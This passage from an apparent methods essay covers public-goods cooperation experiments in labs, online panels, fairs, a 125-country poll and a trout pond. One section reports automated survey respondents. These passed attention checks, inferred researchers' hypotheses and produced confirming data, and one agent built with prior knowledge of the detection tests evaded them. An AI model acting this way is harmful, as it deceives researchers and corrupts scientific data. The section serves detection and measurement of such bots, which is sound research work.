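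These findings are reassuring about students who come for the money, but less informative about people who play at a museum kiosk that pays nothing, or who stop at a stall because they are curious or want to help. A team at a fair could test whether such people play differently by offering cash during randomly chosen hours and only thanks during the others. If the people offered only thanks cooperated more, the researchers would still have to find out whether the payment had changed who took part or only how they played, for instance by giving everyone the same stakes once they had sat down.

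Outside the university, it is hard to learn anything about people who don't come to a session. Frijters, Kong and Liu (2015), listed by Gneezy and Imas, used interviews in hotel rooms and over the phone to compare a representative population of Chinese migrants with migrants who selected themselves into a study. A phone call can reach people who would never travel to a session, but it also changes the setting. Researchers who compare the two groups therefore have to separate the effect of the call from the traits of the people who could only be reached by phone.

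### Careless and practised workers online

Online panels reach people of working age who would never enter a university laboratory, but the workers choose for themselves which studies to take.

Some workers pay little attention. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Careless answers are hard to spot in a public-goods game, because every number from 0 to 20 is a legitimate choice. Someone who picks numbers at random gives 10 tokens on average and so looks fairly generous. If attentive people give 6 tokens on average and a tenth of the sample answers at random, the overall average rises to 6.4, and any difference between two versions of the game shrinks by a tenth.

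Other workers are attentive enough but are not who they claim to be. Leib Litman and colleagues showed pictures of objects to Mechanical Turk workers who had a record of poor answers. In 96 per cent of cases, these workers used Indian English names for the objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews with suspect participants confirmed that they were people, not programs. Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because he cofounded CloudResearch, a company that competes on the quality of its participants, but the evidence is still persuasive. It matters for cooperation games because a researcher who took these workers for Americans would have genuine choices from people in the wrong country.

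Panel workers also have a lot of practice at taking studies. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific in which 40 per cent had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the records of 408 Prolific workers, who had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of almost 1,750 each. People with that much experience may well have come across a public-goods game before and worked out that they earn more by keeping the money, whereas most visitors to a fair would be new to the game in the first round.

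### Answers written by AI

Since 2025, much of the debate has been about whether the respondent is a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports building an automated respondent that passed standard attention checks in 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that appeared to confirm it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

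Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that showing a program can do something does not establish how many programs are doing it. They distinguish between people who ask a chatbot for help, programs that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and programs that maintain a panel account with no human involved. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only that a program can complete a survey from a link, which is far easier than maintaining a credible account. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

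Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected that bots had entered Prolific, and their main evidence was the pattern of response times in one of their own datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that such patterns cannot establish the presence of bots, but they still consider online studies vulnerable.

Several teams have since tried to measure the problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI help in surveys of 250 people. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same tests to 893 people on seven platforms and to 211 people in person.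 Sehgal and colleagues compared their workers' submissions with ChatGPT histories the workers had donated.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Responses written with AI help | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents that were automated agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
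| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied or shaped an answer | 1% | Not studied |

The figures differ partly because some are shares of people and others are shares of submissions. A person who once asks a chatbot to phrase an opinion counts as a user, but affects only one submission out of hundreds. Among the workers whom Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the affected submissions. The figures also depend on the task. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. A game that asks for a number gives people less to copy, but 53 per cent of the affected submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included help with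 a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

The figure of 1 per cent could be too high or too low. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises it, but most also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have, so it could miss some AI use. Researchers would be unwise to rely on honest reporting or on workers' fear of losing their pay, because workers were paid for 99.6 per cent of the submissions made with AI help, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly forbade it.

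Commercial interests complicate the comparison between platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study by Gordon and colleagues, which used a detection tool the company had made. But Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that Prolific's failure rate was at the low end. At 6 per cent, it was not significantly different from the 2.4 per cent among people tested in person. The evidence against Mechanical Turk is consistent, and the platform has not accepted new customers since the end of July 2026.

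The tests in Zhang and colleagues' study also detected every fully automated agent that ran on an extended version of Westwood's instructions. They missed only an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Using it would lose money for now, but the cost could fall quickly.

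A public-goods game is more vulnerable to automated accounts than a questionnaire because players see what their groupmates give. If 1 per cent of accounts are automated and the software forms groups of four at random, about 4 per cent of groups contain at least one. Gordon and colleagues found that 11 to 16 per cent of accounts on Mechanical Turk were automated, which would affect 37 to 50 per cent of groups. Deleting the automated player afterwards does not repair the data, because the other three have already responded to it. Gordon and colleagues nevertheless found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted writing.

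### What physical presence solves

Staff at a festival stall can see who is holding the tablet, which rules out automated agents and purchased accounts and makes playing twice difficult. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe the people who send agents to surveys as participants trying to earn a few dollars. A museum kiosk that pays nothing gives nobody that reason to cheat, even without staff, although a bored child can still press buttons at random.

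People who take part in person can also be inattentive, and a visitor watching the parade can misread the rules as easily as a worker at home with the television on. Zhang and colleagues discarded some of their 12 tests because more than 16 per cent of the people they met in person failed them.

Westwood has suggested that researchers may have to return to student samples and to address-based sampling, which draws homes at random from a list. Both would make it easier to confirm that a person is answering, but only address-based sampling also gives people a chance of selection whether or not they would have come forward on their own.

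### One choice in 125 countries

Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll call randomly drawn phone numbers, mostly in rich countries, and visit randomly drawn addresses, mostly in poor ones. Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026) used the poll of 2021 and 2022 for *Homo cooperans*, a study of 101,123 participants in 125 countries, published in *Science*. About 92 per cent of the world's adults live in those countries.

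The researchers matched each person with a stranger from the same country and offered two options:

- Receive 100 US dollars.
- Receive 70 US dollars. If the other person also chose this option, the researchers would donate 400 dollars to fight global warming.

Andre and colleagues converted the amounts to match local prices. They write in their working paper that they had considered a public-goods game in which people could give any amount, but some participants in pre-tests had trouble understanding it. In 114 countries, the choice could have real consequences: the researchers would draw one country and carry out the decisions of one in ten participants there. Each participant therefore had a 1 in 1,140 chance of payment, and giving up 30 dollars cost a cooperator less than 3 cents on average. In the remaining 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical.

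Some selection remains even when people are drawn at random. According to the replication instructions by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026), the raw data cover 129,902 respondents, over a fifth more than the study analysed. People could decline the game or refuse to answer, which presumably explains much of the difference. Without weights, the cooperation rate would be about 54 per cent if all the missing respondents had kept the 100 dollars, and about 76 per cent if they had all cooperated. That range is wide, but far narrower than the 3 to 98 per cent at the imaginary stall. It doesn't account for people who never answered Gallup's call. The researchers could correct for their absence only by weighting on traits such as age, education and region.

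Worldwide, 69 per cent chose to cooperate, while people expected only 47 per cent of others in their country to do so. The worldwide rate weights countries by population, so it depends heavily on the largest ones. In the working paper, which covers about half of the participants, national rates ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to 91 or 92 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that in 124 of the 125 countries, people underestimated how many others would cooperate. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but people expected only 47.6 per cent to do so. Some of the gap may arise because people with no idea how many out of 100 would cooperate say 50, which is too low in the 121 countries where more than half cooperated.

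To see whether such beliefs matter, the researchers told a random half of the sample, before they chose, that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem, without revealing the cooperation rate. This raised both expectations and cooperation, though cooperation rose "modestly" according to SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), from the research institute where Andre works. Because both the sample and the assignment were random, the result is less open to the objection that only volunteers at one event would respond this way. It is less clear why people responded, since hearing that most people worry about the climate may change what a person expects of a stranger, but may also make the donation seem more worthwhile or keeping the money more shameful.

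The rules themselves give expectations unusual weight. In the standard public-goods game, a token does the group the same good whatever the others do. Here, a lone cooperator gives up 30 dollars and nothing reaches the climate. Suppose someone values the 400-dollar donation as much as v dollars for themselves and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is then worthwhile if:

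q × v > 30

At the expected cooperation rate of 47 per cent, cooperating is worthwhile only for people who value the donation at more than 64 dollars. At the true rate of 69 per cent, that threshold falls to 43 dollars. A person who values the donation at 50 dollars should therefore switch from keeping the money to cooperating on learning the true rate, without becoming more generous. The link between expectations and cooperation was very strong in Finland and much weaker in Egypt.

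The climate donation is the main reason not to compare the 69 per cent with contributions in a standard game. In a standard game, the money in the common pot goes to the players, while this donation mostly benefits distant strangers. Somebody who would share with a group may keep the 100 dollars because they doubt global warming or charities, and a keen environmentalist may donate here but free-ride among neighbours. Andre and colleagues compared their national rates with those from an online prisoner's dilemma in 42 countries, in which cooperating gave money to the other player. Countries that cooperated more in one game tended to do so in the other, but cooperation rates in the climate game accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation between countries in the prisoner's dilemma.

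## What control is lost and how it can be regained

Researchers learn little about cooperation, even from a representative sample, if the players misunderstand the rules, have heard from a friend how to play, or cannot concentrate. In a laboratory, researchers guard against these problems with partitions, silence and fixed appointments, though misunderstanding is common there too. At a fair or in a village, they have to find substitutes for these controls.

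### Generosity or misunderstanding?

The selfish choice in a public-goods game is to give nothing, so a selfish player who gives something by mistake looks generous. Suppose 70 per cent of players understand the game and give an average of 4 of their 20 tokens, while the other 30 per cent do not and give an average of 10. The overall average is 5.8 tokens, and just over half of the tokens given come from people who may not have wanted to help anyone.

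Researchers can test whether people contribute out of confusion by replacing the other players with computers, so that a contribution benefits nobody else in the game. Houser and Kurzban (2002) used this method in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* and attributed about half of the cooperation in their standard game to confusion.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested 616 people in Lausanne, most of them students. They used the standard rules, with groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 per token. Everyone first made one choice with three computer partners that played at random. The researchers explained that this choice would not affect any other participant's earnings, yet 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the tokens.

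The participants then played nine rounds with real people. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what their groupmates had given, some saw both and some saw neither. If contributions fall because cooperators are disappointed in their groupmates, seeing what the groupmates gave should be enough to cause the decline. If contributions fall because people are learning how the game pays, seeing their own earnings should matter more.

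Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent of the tokens in groups that saw only earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent in groups that saw only contributions. The decline was 1.5 percentage points per round faster when players saw earnings as well as contributions than when they saw only contributions. This is the strongest evidence for learning, because players who understood the rules could already have calculated their earnings from the contributions. Seeing the others' contributions did not significantly speed up the decline compared with seeing nothing. But only 21 groups saw nothing, so this comparison is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to 2.2 points per round.

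Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this more directly with 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three. About half read an extra paragraph explaining that a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and that the group earns the most when everyone gives everything. If confusion caused the giving, this explanation should have reduced it. Yet 67 per cent of the informed students were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Over ten rounds the informed students gave 7.5 tokens on average and the others 9.1, but the difference was not significant.

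Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual pattern of cooperation. Their result supports conditional cooperation, but with only 31 groups and no adjustment for other variables, they could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 3.4 tokens in the repeated game. The extra paragraph also did not significantly raise the number of test questions answered correctly, so it may not have removed much confusion.

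There is further evidence that people care who receives the money. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), people gave more to human partners than to computers. Players had to pass a quiz before starting, and at most 4 per cent then failed a question about how much a selfish player should give. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of players in one of the two experiments failed a different question, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no, but a player may know the right amount for one example and still believe that giving more will lead the others to give more in the same round.

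Other studies also disagree. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, used data from 237 published games and favour learning as the explanation for the decline. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version that gave players limited information. It found that simple learning could not produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators, and that confusion does not necessarily raise the average contribution. For example, if people who understand the game give 14 tokens and confused people give 10, confusion lowers the average. Social motives and mistakes probably both influence contributions, in proportions that vary with the instructions and the players.

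Researchers at a fair can't assume that the level of confusion measured in a laboratory applies to their players. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) recommend testing whether players know which choice earns them the most and which earns the group the most. They also report that measured confusion changed when the game asked people to take from the pot instead of giving to it, so a team that rewrites the instructions for a festival should test whether players understand the new version.

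Dropping people who fail a comprehension quiz makes the sample less like the public. If one version of the game is harder, it also makes the people who played each version less comparable. It is safer to record the first answers, explain the rules again, keep everyone, and report the result with and without those who failed. At the Barcelona climate game, Vicens and colleagues had staff go through the instructions with participants. This probably helped, but readers can't learn from an explanation alone how many people understood.

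### News from the next village

Players can also learn about a game before they arrive. *Identifying communication spillovers in lab-in-the-field experiments* (Coutts, 2022) describes an example from public-goods games that Coutts helped run in the Rusizi district of Rwanda in 2013. In one village, everyone contributed the maximum. A woman there explained that a friend in a neighbouring village had played two days earlier and advised her to give everything, and that she had told the others before the researchers came.

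The analysis covers 147 villages, which the team visited over three months. In each one, twelve randomly selected people received 400 Rwandan francs each, worth about 60 US cents, and chose in private how much to put into a common fund. The researchers tripled the fund and divided it equally, so givers got back a quarter of a franc for each franc they put in. People gave 255 francs on average, or 64 per cent of what they had received.

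Coutts estimated the effect of talk by comparing villages that had a neighbouring village that had already played the game to villages that did not. The main analysis counted villages as neighbours if they were within 1.75 kilometres of each other, which gave 73 villages with an earlier neighbour and 74 without. The difference between the two groups could be misleading if, for instance, the team had visited the more cooperative villages last.

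The team planned the order of its visits rather than drawing it at random. But the planner did not know the villages and had only a few facts about each: its sector (an administrative area), its size, its distance from the team's base and from a paved road, and the number of other study villages nearby. Heavy rain also forced some changes. Coutts matched villages that were similar on these facts but differed in whether a neighbouring village had already played. If the planner knew nothing else relevant, the remaining differences in order were close to random.

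People in villages with a neighbour that had been visited earlier gave 28 to 36 francs (11 to 14 per cent) more. When Coutts widened the definition of a neighbour to 2.5 kilometres or more, the effect was no longer significant, although few villages without an earlier-visited neighbour then remained for comparison. Coutts also generated alternative visiting orders that kept the planner's order of sectors. The real estimates were larger than at least 99 per cent of those from the alternative orders, so chance in the scheduling is unlikely to explain the effect.

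Nobody recorded what people said, so the reason for the increase is less certain. Coutts suggests that talk raised people's expectations and that conditional cooperators then gave more. The increase appeared only in villages with many people whom Coutts classified as conditional cooperators, but the classification was rough. It depended on whether a person's second-round contribution was close to the most common one in the first round. Average contributions were almost the same whether the earlier neighbour had given a lot or a little, at 270 and 269 francs.

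Talk also affected a comparison between versions of the game. In a second round, about half the villages repeated the game, while the others played a version with rewards, penalties or a shared risk. The new rules raised contributions in villages with no neighbour that had played earlier, but made no significant difference in the others, where giving was already high. The effect was not significant across all villages combined, so a researcher who ignored the talk would have concluded that the new rules did little.

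The bias may also be downwards. Coutts mentions that the editor handling the paper had seen contributions fall from session to session among microcredit borrowers who played at the same place. Researchers therefore can't correct for talk by subtracting a standard amount, and have to prevent it or measure it.

Coutts recommends at least 5 kilometres between session locations. Where that is impossible, researchers should run sessions at the same time, or keep the next players in a supervised waiting room until the previous ones have left. If they must run sessions with connected people one after another, they should do so within a day, and randomise and record the order so that they can check afterwards whether players talked. About two thirds of 17 recent articles that Coutts reviewed did not mention the problem.

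A 5-kilometre gap is impossible at a fair, and people who have just played may walk past those waiting to play. A separate exit, a waiting area and letting many people play at once on tablets would reduce contact between them. Staff can also ask players, after they have chosen, what they had heard about the game. Comparing morning with afternoon players is less informative because different people come at different times.

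### Noise before the game in Heidelberg

Fairs are loud, and noise could make people less willing to help or less able to follow instructions. For *The Effect of Ambient Noise on Cooperation in Public Good Games*, Diederich (2014) ran seven sessions with 112 students at Heidelberg University. In some sessions, the students spent 25 minutes proofreading while loudspeakers played traffic, aircraft, a jackhammer, a ringing telephone and bursts of static. The noise averaged about 65 decibels, with bursts of about 75, compared with 45 in the quiet sessions. All the students then played ten rounds of the standard game in groups of four.

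Students who had heard the noise gave less in every round. They started at 9.9 tokens and finished at 3.4, while the others started at 11.7 and finished at 4.5. With only 28 groups, the average difference of about two tokens was not statistically significant. The same four people produced all ten of a group's results, so treating each round as separate evidence is misleading. It makes the difference look highly significant, with a p-value below 0.002.

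Diederich did find a significant reduction among bachelor's and master's students after adjusting for other traits. But subgroup results from such a small sample are weak evidence, and the two groups of students also differed before the game. Social scientists made up 62.5 per cent of those who heard the noise and 33.3 per cent of those who did not. Diederich assigned whole sessions to noise or quiet, so a few sessions with many economists could unbalance the comparison.

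The experiment tests how noise affects later choices, whereas a festival visitor chooses while the band is playing. Noise at that moment might cause more mistakes. All eight Heidelberg students who failed to enter their proofreading results in time were in the noisy sessions. Researchers at a fair can measure the sound level in each session and run both versions of their game in the same room at the same time, so that the band disturbs both equally.

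### Friends, onlookers and small prizes

Many people come to a fair with friends or family, and if they play in the same group, the payoffs may no longer form a dilemma. In the standard game, each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player. A couple who share their money get back 0.8 between them for each token they put in, so they still lose money by giving. Three friends who have agreed to split their winnings get back 1.2, so they earn the most by giving everything.

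Knowing who is in the group can also affect how much people give. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation in an Artefactual Public Goods Field Experiment* (2025) describes a single-round game in Namibian villages, in which each member of a four-person group could give up to ten coins and the researcher doubled the total. Some randomly chosen participants sat with their group and knew who their partners were. Others could see eleven possible partners but never learned which three were theirs. Choices stayed secret in both versions, and people gave less when they knew who their partners were.

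Identifying the group did not make players more generous, perhaps because nobody could see who had given, so it put their reputations at little risk. It may also have reminded some people of neighbours they did not trust. At a fair, staff can ask who came together, place companions in different groups and record any exceptions.

Onlookers create a different problem because they may see what players choose. At Tàrrega, passers-by watched the game, so some players may have wanted to look kind. A screen around the tablet protects privacy but removes some of the spectacle that attracts people to the stall. Researchers could test whether an audience matters by putting up the screen for a randomly chosen half of the groups.

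The prizes at such events are often worth less than a euro per person. Burton-Chellew and Guérin, who paid half a Swiss franc for 20 tokens, cite research in which larger stakes generally made little difference. Yet on *Golden Balls*, contestants split much less often as jackpots rose from a few hundred pounds to several thousand. The show's rules and audience were different, so neither finding shows what would happen at a fair. Researchers on a tight budget could pay ten times as much in a random tenth of the groups and compare the results.

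### When software takes a player's place

Players rarely leave a laboratory game partway through, but at a festival they may have to, for example to run after a child. In the Barcelona climate game, the software made random contributions for anyone who stopped responding. Vicens and colleagues excluded those players, keeping 320 of the 324, and counted 50 of the 54 games as valid when they plotted the contributions in each round.

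As with automated accounts online, the other players had already seen the software's choices. The software can also help a group reach the 120-euro target. If it picks 0, 2 and 4 euros equally often, it gives 2 euros a round on average, or 20 over ten rounds. That is one sixth of the target, so the group is more likely to succeed than one with a person who gives nothing.

Continuing without the missing player also changes the payoffs, whether or not the researchers adjust the multiplier. If one of four players leaves and the multiplier stays at 1.6, the return on each token rises from 0.4 to 0.53, so the remaining players lose less on each token they contribute. If the researchers lower the multiplier to keep the return at 0.4, each token produces less for the group.

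Researchers should choose a rule for handling groups that lose players before the event and tell players about it. They can then report results both for all groups as originally assigned and for only the groups that stayed complete, in case one version of the game caused more people to leave.

### Why 324 players may count as 162

Players who see one another's contributions are not independent observations. If one person gives a lot in the first round and three others follow, the four high contributions partly reflect one person's choice. Members of a group may also behave alike because they heard the same unclear explanation. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-group correlation, ρ, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than people in different groups and 1 if everyone in a group behaves identically.

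The design effect shows how much the similarity inflates the variance of an average. For groups of m people:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The Barcelona climate game had 54 groups of six players. If the within-group correlation were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 324 players would provide as much information about the average as 324 / 2 = 162 independent people. The margin of error would be about 41 per cent wider than with 324 independent people. Other correlations would give very different results.

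| Assumed within-group correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 324 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 216 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 93 |
| 1 | 6 | 54 |

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real figure for the climate game may have been lower. Every group was aiming for 120 euros, so when one member gave more, the others could give less. This lowers the correlation and can make it negative. A positive correlation is more likely in an ordinary public-goods game, where conditional cooperators raise or lower their contributions as others do.

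If players make one choice and learn nothing about their groupmates beforehand, they cannot influence one another through the game. But people in the same session still share the weather, the noise and the staff member who explained the rules. Suppose the 54 groups play in 18 sessions of three groups each, and the average correlation between two people's choices in a session is 0.1. If the researchers assign whole sessions to one version of the game or the other, each session is a cluster of 18 people. The design effect becomes 1 + 17 × 0.1 = 2.7, so the 324 players provide as much statistical information as 120 independent players.

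If researchers at a two-day event run one version of the game on Saturday and the other on Sunday, any difference between the versions could be due to the day, and adding players would not help. Even assigning versions to sessions at random can easily give one version most of the busy afternoon sessions. It is usually best to randomise groups within each session, so that both versions run side by side on different tablets. If a treatment affects the whole room, as noise does, researchers can pair neighbouring sessions and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair receives it. They should then analyse the results by session.

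Playing more rounds measures each group's behaviour more precisely, but researchers need to recruit more groups to learn how other groups would have behaved.

### What large controlled experiments do better

Festival teams can usually test only one or two versions of a game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions with 7,100 people recruited from online panels. They wanted to know when it helps to allow punishment, in which players pay to reduce one another's earnings. They varied 14 features of the game, including its length, the group size, the return on contributions and whether players could chat, and tested each set of rules with and without punishment.

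Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first set of experiments. But it costs money to both the person who punishes and the person who is punished, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. The researchers therefore measured earnings on a common scale:

normalised efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody gives) / (earnings if everybody gives − earnings if nobody gives)

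In the standard game for four players with 20 tokens each, the group earns 80 if nobody gives and 128 if everybody does. A group that earns 104 has gained 24 of the 48 extra tokens possible, so it scores 0.5.

On average, punishment lowered this score from 0.71 to 0.63. Punishment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80 (43 per cent) in one cluster of similar games and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 (44 per cent) in another. Extremes picked from many results are partly luck, so Alsobay and colleagues ran a second set of games, with 40 new versions and 8 to 12 games of each. In that set, the largest gain was 29 per cent, but the largest loss was again 44 per cent.

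Whether players could communicate predicted the effect of punishment far better than any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. An experimenter who tested punishment at a single festival could find a large benefit or a large loss, depending on seemingly unimportant choices such as whether groupmates could talk. A statistical model trained on the first set of experiments explained about half of the variation in outcomes in the second. None of the 553 people who tried the same prediction task, including 53 academics, did better than the model.

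These experiments also show how to handle some practical problems. Players completed a guided tour of the game with test questions, and the software removed people who stopped playing. When someone left, the researchers recalculated what the remaining players could have earned from that round on. But everyone came from online panels, so the experiments show how the rules affect play, but not how it depends on who is playing or where.

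Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, used a large sample to test the effect of doubling each player's return on a contributed token from 0.4 to 0.8 in groups of four. Giving a token then cost the giver 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the other three players together received 2.4 instead of 1.2. In earlier experiments, mostly with repeated rounds, comparable changes had raised first-round contributions by 17 to 30 percentage points.

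Here each person made only one choice, and doubling the return made no clear difference to contributions. They fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). When the researchers also halved the endowment, to keep the possible gains from full cooperation the same, contributions rose by 4.7 points, which was not significant either. The results were similar among British adults online, Austrian students online and Austrian students in a laboratory.

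The team first noticed in a more complicated experiment that increasing the benefits to society did not affect one-time decisions to cooperate. In that experiment, some people benefited from the public good but could not contribute to it. Natalie Struwe recalls in the University of Innsbruck's *One-time Cooperation Decisions Unaffected by Increased Benefits to Society* that the researchers could not believe the results, checked the data several times and repeated the study with other populations. In all, 2,232 people took part. Players had to enter the cost and return of a contribution correctly before they could continue, so misunderstanding of the basic payoffs is unlikely to explain the result.

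Struwe and colleagues suggest that people did not give more when the return was higher because they did not expect others to give more. People who choose only once also cannot encourage others by setting an example. It may also matter that each person saw only one return and had nothing to compare it with. People do respond when giving makes no sense for the group. In that case, the software company's employees cut their contributions by about half.

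With nearly 240 people for each version, Struwe and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points. If individual contributions vary as much as they assumed when planning the study, a festival team with 50 independent players for each version would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 17.5 points. In a repeated game with a design effect of 2, the difference would have to be about 25 points. A small public experiment may therefore find "no effect" even when there is quite a large one.

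### A checklist for public experiments

To preregister an experiment, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect the data. This matters particularly at an event that they cannot repeat, where it is tempting to look for a more interesting result afterwards. The plan and the final report should cover the following:

- **Question and size.** State the main comparison, the number of groups, the assumed within-group correlation and the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect. Say when recruitment will stop.
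- **Assignment.** Explain whether individuals, groups or sessions receive each version, and how chance decides. Record the day, time and order of every session.
- **Understanding.** Publish the instructions and test questions, report the first answers, and decide beforehand what happens to people who fail.
- **Contact between players.** Describe how staff separate past from future players, and report what players had already heard about the game.
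- **Surroundings.** Record noise, onlookers, and friends or relatives in the same group.
- **Departures.** Fix the rule for missing players, describe exactly how any software chooses, and report how many people left each version and when.
- **Participation.** Count the people whom staff approached, who refused, who started and who finished.
- **Analysis.** Treat groups or sessions as the independent units where players could influence one another or shared a treatment. Report every planned comparison and every change to the plan.

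## When cooperation is a real activity

In most of the games so far, people cooperate by typing a number or handing over tokens. In everyday life they cooperate by doing something, such as picking up litter, or by giving something up, such as a fish they could have caught. Researchers have built social dilemmas into activities like these to see whether people behave as they do with tokens. But in these activities the researchers no longer set exactly what each person gains or loses by cooperating, so they first have to show that the activity was a social dilemma.

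### Two euros for every fish left in the pond

In *From the lab to the field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) turned a morning's fishing into a public-goods game at a commercial trout pond near Tilburg in the Netherlands, where customers normally pay 12.50 euros for four hours. Most participants were Dutch men over fifty who had answered a flyer about a university study. Because they knew that researchers were watching, this was a framed field experiment, not a natural one.

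Up to 16 anglers fished at a time, in groups of four that stayed together for six periods of 40 minutes. They could see everyone at the pond but did not know who was in their group, and they were not allowed to talk. Each angler could catch at most two fish per period and kept whatever they caught. The researchers then replaced the trout that had been caught, so every period began with the same number in the pond.

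For each fish that an angler left uncaught, the other three members of the group received 2 euros each. In any one period:

angler's income = value of own catch + 2 × (6 − fish caught by the other three)

In the standard game, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token. The anglers got back nothing for their own restraint, because Stoop and colleagues wanted to make the conflict more obvious. If nobody caught a fish in any of the six periods, each angler would go home with 72 euros.

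An angler who catches nothing may be cooperating or may be unlucky. The researchers therefore ran control sessions with the same limits and restocking but no payments for uncaught fish. They measured cooperation by how many fewer fish the groups with payments caught than the control groups, and by how many fewer times per minute they cast their rods. Luck affects the casting rate less because anglers decide whether to cast.

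Without a control group, the catch would be a misleading measure of cooperation. In June, the anglers received 62.71 euros on average, so they must have left about 87 per cent of the permitted fish in the pond. Trout seldom bite in warm water, and the control groups caught no more, so the small catch is not evidence of cooperation, although leaving that share would count as very high cooperation in a token game. In September and October, when the fish were biting, the average payment fell to 26.63 euros.

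In both seasons, the groups with payments caught at least as many fish as the control groups. They also cast slightly more often, 0.63 times per minute compared with 0.59. They did not slow down after catching their first fish, and they showed no restraint even in the first period, when players of token games usually cooperate most.

### Was it really a dilemma?

The group gains from leaving a fish in the water only if the angler values catching it at less than the 6 euros that the others receive. Stoop and colleagues checked this using local prices and a survey. Five other ponds within a 90-minute drive charged between 1.95 and 3 euros for each fish caught, and a trout of the same size cost at most 4 euros in local shops. They asked 24 of the pond's customers what they would pay to catch a fish. Four rejected the idea of paying per fish. The other 20 said they would pay 3.50 euros on average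 for the first one, and 18 of them would pay less than 6.

These checks estimated the value of a fish, but cooperating meant giving up fishing itself. In June the average angler caught only about 1.5 fish in a morning. If everyone had stopped fishing, each person would have received about 9 euros more, which is less than customers normally pay for a morning at the pond. Restraint might therefore have left the June groups worse off, in which case their failure to hold back is not evidence of selfishness.

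The autumn sessions are more convincing. Each angler caught about 7.6 fish, and if they had all caught nothing, each would have earned another 45 euros. Even if each fish was worth 4 euros to them and the pleasure of fishing another 12.50, each would have given up only about 43 euros.

The autumn comparison has only four groups with payments and four without. With so few, the statistical test could give a p-value below 0.05 only if every group on one side had caught more than every group on the other. The groups with payments caught more fish (p = 0.057), the opposite of what cooperation would produce. Strong restraint is therefore unlikely, though the test could have missed a modest amount.

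### From real trout to virtual ones

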